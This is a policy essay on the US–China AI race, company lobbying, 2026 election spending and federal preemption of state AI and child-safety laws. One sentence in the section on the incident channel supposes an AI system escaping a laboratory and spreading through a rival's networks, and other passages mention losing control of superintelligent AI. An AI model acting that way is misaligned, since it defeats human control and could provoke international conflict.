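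China often hears from Washington that AI is a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, and Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements might persuade a Chinese official that the first country to build such a system will dominate the others. A more skeptical official might still decide that the Americans mean to try. Either would have a reason to ask for a larger and more secret program, which Americans could then cite as proof that the race had been real all along.

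Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to start racing to superintelligence if the American story takes hold. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. The warning recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." In the model, such officials have an enmity close to 1.

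Abiri describes a similar process in domestic law and calls it "mutually assured deregulation." Each country drops safety rules to get ahead, its rivals do the same, and all of them become more vulnerable.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Export controls have affected Chinese companies more than any speech has, so they may be the stronger provocation. China might also have chosen to race for its own reasons, and then American silence would only have delayed the United States. A Chinese plan that set a target for superintelligence and cited American statements as the reason would be much better evidence.

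AI safety differs from most military competition because each side benefits if the other is careful. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest sharing methods of controlling AI. Sharing them would be a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, though a method that makes AI more obedient would also make it more useful to the rival's army.

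### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments put these commitments in writing, and the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical.

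The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence." The Chinese government's statement still called it AI, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026).

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If an American system escaped from a laboratory and spread through Chinese networks, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

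Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to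 keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Bessent's description leaves the agreement's scope uncertain. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions," then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions." A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second. There is no text to consult, so each government can choose the reading it prefers.

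These commitments could make an accidental war less likely, but they do not limit what either country builds. Rendall and colleagues see verification as a central problem for a treaty that would set such limits, because governments would have to accept close monitoring of their laboratories. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspection would be easier while the most capable models still need enormous data centers.

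### Proposals to limit capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

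They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A laboratory might use it to make a model much better at hacking, yet stay within the limit because the model's predictions of text had not improved.

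Laboratories that distrust each other need a measure they can all check, so Kaplan's objection is serious even for an agreement among American companies. Chinese laboratories would be harder to include. An agreement without them could still slow the competition between American companies, but like a law in one country, it would not bind competitors abroad.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

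The bill's pause would bind only the United States, so it is easy to attack with the race argument. The narrower ban would leave most AI development alone, but it would forbid the one process that might turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage. The United States would therefore take a large risk if it adopted the ban and China carried on, while both countries would benefit greatly if China agreed to the same ban.

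### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed dealing with this problem by getting well ahead first and then using part of the lead to work on safety. The model gives this approach some support. When both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, doubling the leader's advantage doubles the winner's safety, until safety is complete. A laboratory six months ahead can spend two months on extra tests and still be four months ahead, but a laboratory only two weeks ahead would fall behind if it did the same.

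One objection is that countries with a lead rarely use it to hold back. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and the United States kept building bombs. In AI, the Trump administration has given up part of the American advantage in computing power by approving H200 sales to China in return for tariff revenue and a larger market for American chips.

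Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack before the United States reaches superintelligence, and then either accepts American safety rules or is too weak to resist. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

The United States may be months ahead of China, but competition among American companies makes that lead harder to use for safety testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release models of similar ability within weeks of one another. If one of them stopped for two months to run safety tests, it would lose customers to the other two, so none of them can use the country's lead alone. A law that required all three to stop for the same two months could let them use it without changing which of them is ahead.

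## What AI companies gain from the race argument, and how far it persuades

Most of the largest American AI companies tell the government that the country must stay ahead of China. They use this argument to ask for lighter rules, faster construction, access to training data and government contracts. The argument has given them more influence over the White House than over voters. Most voters want the United States to lead in AI but would accept slower progress in return for safety rules.

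### Where the companies' influence comes from

The government doesn't build frontier models, so its armed forces and intelligence agencies have to buy them from a few companies. This gives officials a reason to oppose rules that may slow those companies. According to Transformer, the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of the military contractor Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to him that read "America Must Win the AI War." Palantir, a data company whose chief executive warns that China and Russia could come to "own AI," has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion.

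A company that wants government contracts, in turn, depends on staying on good terms with officials, who can cite national security against it. The Commerce Department cited national security in June 2026 when it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

Developers know much more than officials about what their unreleased models can do. If no law requires them to share this information, they can ask for something in return. In 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily tell the government about their models' abilities and risks in exchange for protection from state laws. If Congress made testing mandatory, officials would get the information without having to offer that protection.

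A company that says regulation would help China also changes what legislators have to prove. Supporters of a testing rule must show that it won't make the country lose its lead, which nobody can measure precisely, while the company can say less about whether its product is safe.

Companies can also present ordinary commercial requests as security needs. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that there is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

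### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI (2025) made the race argument in a 15-page submission to the White House that March, when the administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. It wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." It cited competition with China in support of all five groups of proposals, which covered state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI.

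OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year. It argued that such laws would benefit China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI proposed exempting companies that joined a voluntary federal program from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave California's SB 1047 as an example. States do have more trouble enforcing their laws against a Chinese laboratory with no business in the United States, but a Chinese company that sells to Californians has to obey California law too.

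OpenAI's most dramatic claim was about copyright. It wanted the government to defend training models on copyrighted works as fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of such works without permission. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." OpenAI did not estimate how much worse its models would be without the disputed works. It could also pay to use them, as it already did with several news publishers' work, so losing fair use might raise the company's expenses without ending the country's lead.

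OpenAI suggested a national security waiver from environmental review for data centers. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to move data centers' orders for gas turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues. Biden had used the same law to make AI developers report their safety tests. In October, OpenAI (2025) again told the White House that keeping the American lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy."

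OpenAI's requests about government contracts were easier to defend without citing competition with China. It said federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, and that there was no clear evidence the extra time better protected government data. It also asked for faster security clearances and funding for custom models trained on classified information.

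Some of the proposals would have restricted OpenAI's competitors. The company compared DeepSeek to Huawei, an argument against a foreign product, and suggested that data centers in allied countries ban Chinese chips and any Chinese models that put privacy or security at risk. DeepSeek gave its models away, so a ban would have protected OpenAI's sales as well as its customers' data.

OpenAI's constant references to China don't show that it would have made the same case to a different audience. The White House had in effect invited this kind of answer, since the plan was meant to carry out Trump's order on American leadership in AI. Abiri notes that Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome." According to Just Security, research and civil society groups also wrote about how to advance American leadership.

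### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

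The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Opponents had also argued that it would hurt start-ups and developers of open-weight models, and that Congress should set the rules. The China argument may have added to the pressure for a veto, but it was one of several arguments and not the one Newsom emphasized.

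A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. DeepSeek had released R1 in the meantime, so fear of China should have made him more reluctant to sign. The content of the new bill probably influenced him more, since it did not require testing and gave companies less to oppose.

AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed the costs.

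### Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want the United States to win but disagree about whether China should have American chips. Nvidia argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world," the adoption view David Sacks also holds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Anthropic therefore wants tighter export controls, along with safety rules for American developers.

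Nvidia has a financial interest in its position, because each export license lets it sell more chips. Anthropic's support for export controls also suits its business. Anthropic buys chips, so a ban on sales to China leaves more for it and other American customers, and weakens its Chinese competitors.

*The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, a Daily Wire opinion article by Nathan Leamer, accuses Anthropic of using real dangers from China to justify rules that would protect its market position. Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future, a political network that OpenAI's president helps fund. He argues that most businesses don't need the best model, and that a model with 80 percent of its ability at 20 percent of the cost will win far more customers. He says China could therefore win the market with cheap open-weight models while Anthropic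 concentrated on staying ahead in intelligence.

This is a serious argument about strategy, but Leamer's claim about Anthropic's motives is weaker. He describes its preferred rules as a "regulatory thicket that only Anthropic can navigate," though OpenAI and Google have at least as many lawyers and safety staff, and the rules would also bind Anthropic. His claim is stronger for open-weight models, since limits on them would remove cheap alternatives to Anthropic's products. But he infers from Anthropic's warnings about Chinese models that it wants broad limits.

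OpenAI's position on chips was between Nvidia's and Anthropic's. In its March submission, it wanted to keep advanced chips from China but remove the caps on allied countries' purchases. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tighter controls.

Because the companies disagree, their influence depends partly on who holds office. Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's position, and Trump's has been closer to Nvidia's. Several of Trump's advisers came from the industry, including Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI.

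### Polls on safety and speed

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safety and speed, large majorities choose safety. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to AI that would manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025). This wording favored caution because it named a benefit of going slowly but no drawback.

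In another poll, a majority of registered voters wanted stricter regulation of AI even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead to China. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, and Swartz (2026) reported the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked adults whether the government should keep its safety and data security rules for AI even if they slow progress. Eighty percent said yes, including 79 percent of Republicans, and only 9 percent wanted to put speed first. The question did not mention China. But Gallup's partner was Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes competition with China, so it had little reason to make speed look unpopular.

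The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and presented them with arguments for and against regulation. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21 (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute has an interest in the first result, but that result is similar to Gallup's.

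Voters do not reject the idea of a race. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* found that most considered it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, three times as many named China as the leader in AI development as named the United States, though many were unsure. If the race argument persuaded people, a public this worried about China's progress should want fewer rules.

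People can want to win the race and also want rules without contradicting themselves. They may think that tests cause little delay, or that the United States gains nothing by winning with a dangerous product. They may also doubt what companies say about China. These polls don't show which explanation is right.

The polls also can't show how much a mention of China changes anyone's mind, because everyone in a given poll answered the same question. An experiment would describe the threat from China to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with those of the other half. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, had published a related poll by July 2024, in which 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. The project concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften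 support" for restrictions, but that rapid development remained a minority position.

People who support AI rules at home do not necessarily support a treaty. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May and found that 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

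### The super PACs in 2026

Two rival networks of AI super PACs were active in 2026. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a national rule that overrides state AI laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. It also said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

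Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The two networks spent $50.7 million of this in the primaries, mostly in races with uncertain outcomes. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two groups' spending on Bores, $21.3 million.

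Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent without electing an ally. The loss might still discourage other state legislators from writing such laws. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that this was one of the network's aims.

The networks spent much less on close races in November. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its one large investment in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

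A super PAC can easily get a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. By the morning after the election, the crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the groups' money came from the crypto industry, so these losses are weak evidence about AI in particular.

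Supporters of AI regulation had better results in November. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports on Tomorrow Together, a group that supports candidates who favor rules for AI and data centers. Its preferred candidates won all six races in which it spent money. The same caution about success rates applies here, and Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which supports regulation.

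The national swing to the Democrats explains many of the results. Most Republicans in close races who had support from either AI network lost, including those Public First had helped. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named the cost of living, corruption and the war with Iran.

The advertising also makes the elections a poor test of the race argument. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Two of the AI super PAC ads gave voters no information about AI or China. One, from Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA," and the other called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior."

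Local votes on data centers tested the race argument more directly. OpenAI and the White House had said rapid construction was necessary to beat China, yet on the same day in November voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who vote on a building near their homes also think about electricity bills, water and noise. The national race did not outweigh these concerns, though the companies might have done better if the benefits had also been local.

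A super PAC can influence legislators who fear it even if it wins few elections. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after November. He predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. The Democrats' majorities make this more likely, but Trump could still veto the bill.

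### Which policies the argument changed

Companies can get officials to listen, and even choose what those officials discuss, without winning a vote. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. Such donations can help a company get a meeting, but they aren't evidence that the meeting changed a policy. Several policies that companies welcomed had other causes.

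Trump would almost certainly have repealed Biden's AI order even without the race argument. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it in July 2024, partly because the party saw the order as a way to promote left-wing ideas. Sacks later cited DeepSeek's R1 in defense of the repeal, but R1 came out too late to have caused it.

The push for data centers and power plants also had support that didn't depend on the race argument. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, two months before OpenAI sent its proposals. Competition with China gave him another reason to speed up construction, but he already wanted more drilling and faster permits.

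OpenAI did not get everything it asked for in the name of beating China. The Action Plan left out copyright, so fair use remained a question for the courts. OpenAI had also proposed keeping Biden's AI Diffusion Rule with changes, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it two months later.

The companies' campaign against state AI laws had more success with the White House than with Congress. The Action Plan discouraged strict state laws four months after OpenAI's submission, and Trump's December order relied openly on the race argument. But in July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Companies that dislike following 50 sets of rules would have sought preemption even without a Chinese rival, as other industries have, but the race argument probably made their request more urgent to the White House.

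The race claim had its clearest effect on export controls, which would make little sense without a rival to slow down. The controls cost Nvidia sales and gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. The later decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is the best example of a company changing policy with its own version of the argument. Jensen Huang of Nvidia lobbied for the sales, and the Commerce Department then justified them as good for national security, although the tariff on the chips also gave Trump a financial reason to agree. Nvidia was less persuasive in Congress, whose leaders have backed a ban on selling China the more powerful Blackwell chips.

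## State AI laws and state social media laws under threat of federal override

Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to override state laws on AI and on children's online safety. Neither effort had succeeded by early December 2026. Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws, citing a race with foreign adversaries, but he ordered nothing similar against state social media laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

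In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, without creating federal rules to replace them. The clause also covered "automated decision systems," which included software that makes recommendations to influence people's decisions. Social media feeds arguably do this, so the clause might also have blocked state laws on addictive feeds.

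Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, and other defenders cited the race with China. They also complained about the cost of following 50 sets of rules, which companies would face even if China had no AI industry.

Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors. Senate rules limit a budget bill to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz made the moratorium a condition of broadband funding. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She soon abandoned the deal, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

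The margin exaggerates opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. But Republicans controlled the Senate, and the race argument did not persuade enough of them to keep the moratorium in their party's bill.

In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to add a single federal AI standard to the annual defense bill or pass one separately. Otherwise, he wrote on social media, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." No other attempt to override state laws cited competition with China so plainly. Attorneys general from both parties objected again, and congressional leaders left the measure out of the defense bill.

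### The December 2025 order

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11. It refers to "adversaries" but does not name China. Besides creating the task force and threatening states' broadband money, the order gave several agencies tasks, which *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. Other agencies were to consider giving some grants only to states that agree not to enforce their AI laws.

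A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power, and no statute clearly gives either commission that power over AI. Much of the order's force therefore came from the threat of lawsuits and lost grants. A legislator in a small state might drop a bill to avoid either one, even if the state would probably win in court.

### The Colorado case

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against a state AI law for the first time, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order named.

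The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. Colorado required companies to guard against unequal outcomes between groups. The department argued that companies could do so only by taking race and sex into account when they built their models. It also objected that the law's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

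The race with China was not part of this legal argument. If the department was right about the Constitution, Colorado's law would have been invalid even without a foreign competitor. The department did say in its press release that "America's success in the AI race" would depend on removing barriers to innovation and adoption (quoted in Proskauer 2026).

The argument that America must win the AI race is of little use in court. A judge can void a state law only if it conflicts with valid federal law or violates the Constitution, and Congress had passed no statute to protect American companies' lead. Trump's order proposed arguing that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce outside the state. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the affected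 farms were in other states.

Colorado's legislature has since rewritten the law. The lawsuit may have contributed, but businesses had been asking for changes since 2024, and legislators had already postponed the law from February to June 2026.

### The AI bills of 2026

The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 was narrower than the moratorium. Roll Call reported that it would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Colorado's rules for employers and lenders that use AI would mostly have stayed in force, even though Colorado's law was the one Trump had singled out.

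Unlike the moratorium, the draft contained federal rules to replace the state ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

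Obernolte said the draft would help the United States "lead the world in AI," and Trahan said it would let the country set the global standard. Neither named China in the statements Roll Call quoted. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake." He argued that state legislators had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

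The sponsors of July's FRONTIER Act mainly complained about the patchwork of state rules, although one, Erin Houchin, also cited the country's adversaries.

Some companies that favor regulation also want to limit state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic, which had opposed the ten-year moratorium, said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

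### The bills on children's online safety

State social media laws also faced a serious threat. In early 2026 the House was considering a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) that would have overridden many of them. In February, 40 attorneys general wrote that they could not support this version, according to their national association, NAAG. They objected that it preempted state law too broadly and left out the duty of care included in the Senate's bill. The House version instead required companies to keep "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a shorter list of harms.

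In March a House committee combined KOSA with other measures into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. Only Republicans voted for it. In May, 44 attorneys general opposed this bill too. Their letter (State Attorneys General, 2026) lists separate preemption clauses for online obscenity, social media, games and AI chatbots.

The letter also describes the gap a weak federal rule can leave. The bill's chatbot rules did not cover chat functions that were "incidental" to a platform's main purpose. Meta might have argued that an AI assistant inside Instagram was incidental and so exempt. A state that passed its own rule for such assistants could then have faced a claim that federal law overrode that rule.

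Rozen (2026) reported in *Republican attorneys general split with House party members* that more than a dozen of the signatories were Republicans. They included the attorneys general of Tennessee, Alabama and Utah, states that had passed their own laws on children's screen time. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee, had said a more expansive bill could face court challenges.

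In June, Guthrie and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a version that made the federal standards a minimum for states instead of a maximum. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Pallone as saying that states could pass stronger laws, "including those with a duty of care." The House passed the bill 267 to 117 on June 29 under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, a threshold it cleared by 11 votes.

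The bill's text supports Pallone's description. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the bill would override state laws only if they "conflict" with it. That word alone would not protect the states, because courts find a conflict both when a company can't obey both laws and when a state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes. A stricter state law might be such an obstacle if Congress wanted uniform rules. The bill reduces this risk by expressly preserving state laws that give "greater protection to minors."

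The bill also preserves state contract, personal injury and product liability law. This weakens a warning from Senator Maria Cantwell, who said companies could use the bill to get lawsuits thrown out. A company could still tell a jury that it had followed the federal rules. State attorneys general would have to notify the FTC before suing under the new law and let the agency intervene.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the attorneys general's letter "weighed heavily" on her decision to vote no, according to Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026). The letter addressed the March version, so part of its case against preemption was out of date by the vote, but its complaint about the missing duty of care still applied.

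The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA on August 5, as Hagen reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The bill includes a duty of care and keeps states' authority to pass similar protections. The House and Senate must agree on one text before any bill can become law.

In November, 45 attorneys general asked Congress to pass the Senate version. They had recently secured protections for minors without it. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress* (2026), a $17 billion settlement between Meta and a group of states requires daily time limits, restrictions on nighttime use and stronger parental controls for users under 18. But the settlement binds only Meta and lasts for a fixed term, and the attorneys general wanted a lasting federal standard that would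 cover every platform and let states add to it.

### Where China was the stated reason

The table compares the main attempts to override state laws.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | Was a race with a rival a stated reason? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year AI moratorium, 2025 | Ban on enforcing most AI laws | Yes | Senate removed it |
| Defense bill proposal, November 2025 | Single federal AI standard | Yes, China by name | Leaders left it out |
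| Trump's order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | Yes, "adversaries" | In effect |
| Colorado case, April 2026 | Challenge to one AI law | Only in the press release | Colorado rewrote the law |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on AI development | American leadership, no named rival | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Uniform national standard | "Adversaries," from one sponsor | Not law |
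| House KOSA and March KIDS Act, 2026 | Broad override of child-safety laws | No | June version replaced them |
| June KIDS Act, 2026 | Floor | No | House passed it |
| Senate KOSA, 2026 | Floor | No | Committee approved it |

Supporters of overriding state AI laws cited China most in 2025, when Trump and his allies wanted to remove those laws without agreeing on detailed federal rules to replace them. Differences among state laws are a reason to pass one national law, but a poor reason to have no law at all. The claim that the US is in an AI race with China supplied the missing justification, because it implied that having no rules was itself valuable. Once bills contained federal safety rules, their sponsors could defend them as better than the states' rules.

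In the debate about children, supporters and opponents argued about safety, free speech and the power of states. The attorneys general's May letter does not mention China, and neither do the legislators whom Roll Call and Politico quoted on the KIDS Act.

### Whether the missing race claim protected social media laws

House Republicans wanted to override state child-safety laws without citing a foreign rival, so lawmakers can attempt preemption without claiming that the country is in a race. Congress has overridden state technology laws for commercial reasons before. In 2003 it passed a national junk email law that displaced a much stricter California law shortly before the state law was due to take effect.

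The race claim better explains what the president did. Trump needed a reason for the federal government to act against the states before Congress had set any policy, and his order presented the race as that reason. He would have had difficulty arguing that a Utah law on teenagers' accounts endangered the country. But he also had political reasons to leave such laws alone, since many came from Republican states.

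### Section 230 and the NetChoice lawsuits

Social media companies also had less need of federal help because they already had two defenses against state laws, Section 230 and the First Amendment. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has used the First Amendment to challenge laws in many states.

NetChoice won many of these cases. A federal judge blocked Utah's revised law on minors' accounts in 2024, and judges struck down parental consent laws in Arkansas and Ohio in 2025. California's law on designing services for children has been in court since 2022. In 2024 an appeals court kept part of the law on hold because it required companies to assess whether children might see harmful material, in effect making them censors for the state. A judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

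The outcome often depends on which constitutional test a court uses. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means. Few laws survive this test. A rule that applies regardless of what people say, such as a ban on notifications at night, may face only intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have found that some limits on design features do not restrict speech.

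In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a platform engages in protected expression when it chooses which posts to display under its own content standards. The Court did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to what users do. A law against such feeds may therefore be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a law against harmful posts.

States have since won more often in court. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check and parental consent law while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Appeals courts let California enforce most of its limits on addictive feeds and let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for younger children.

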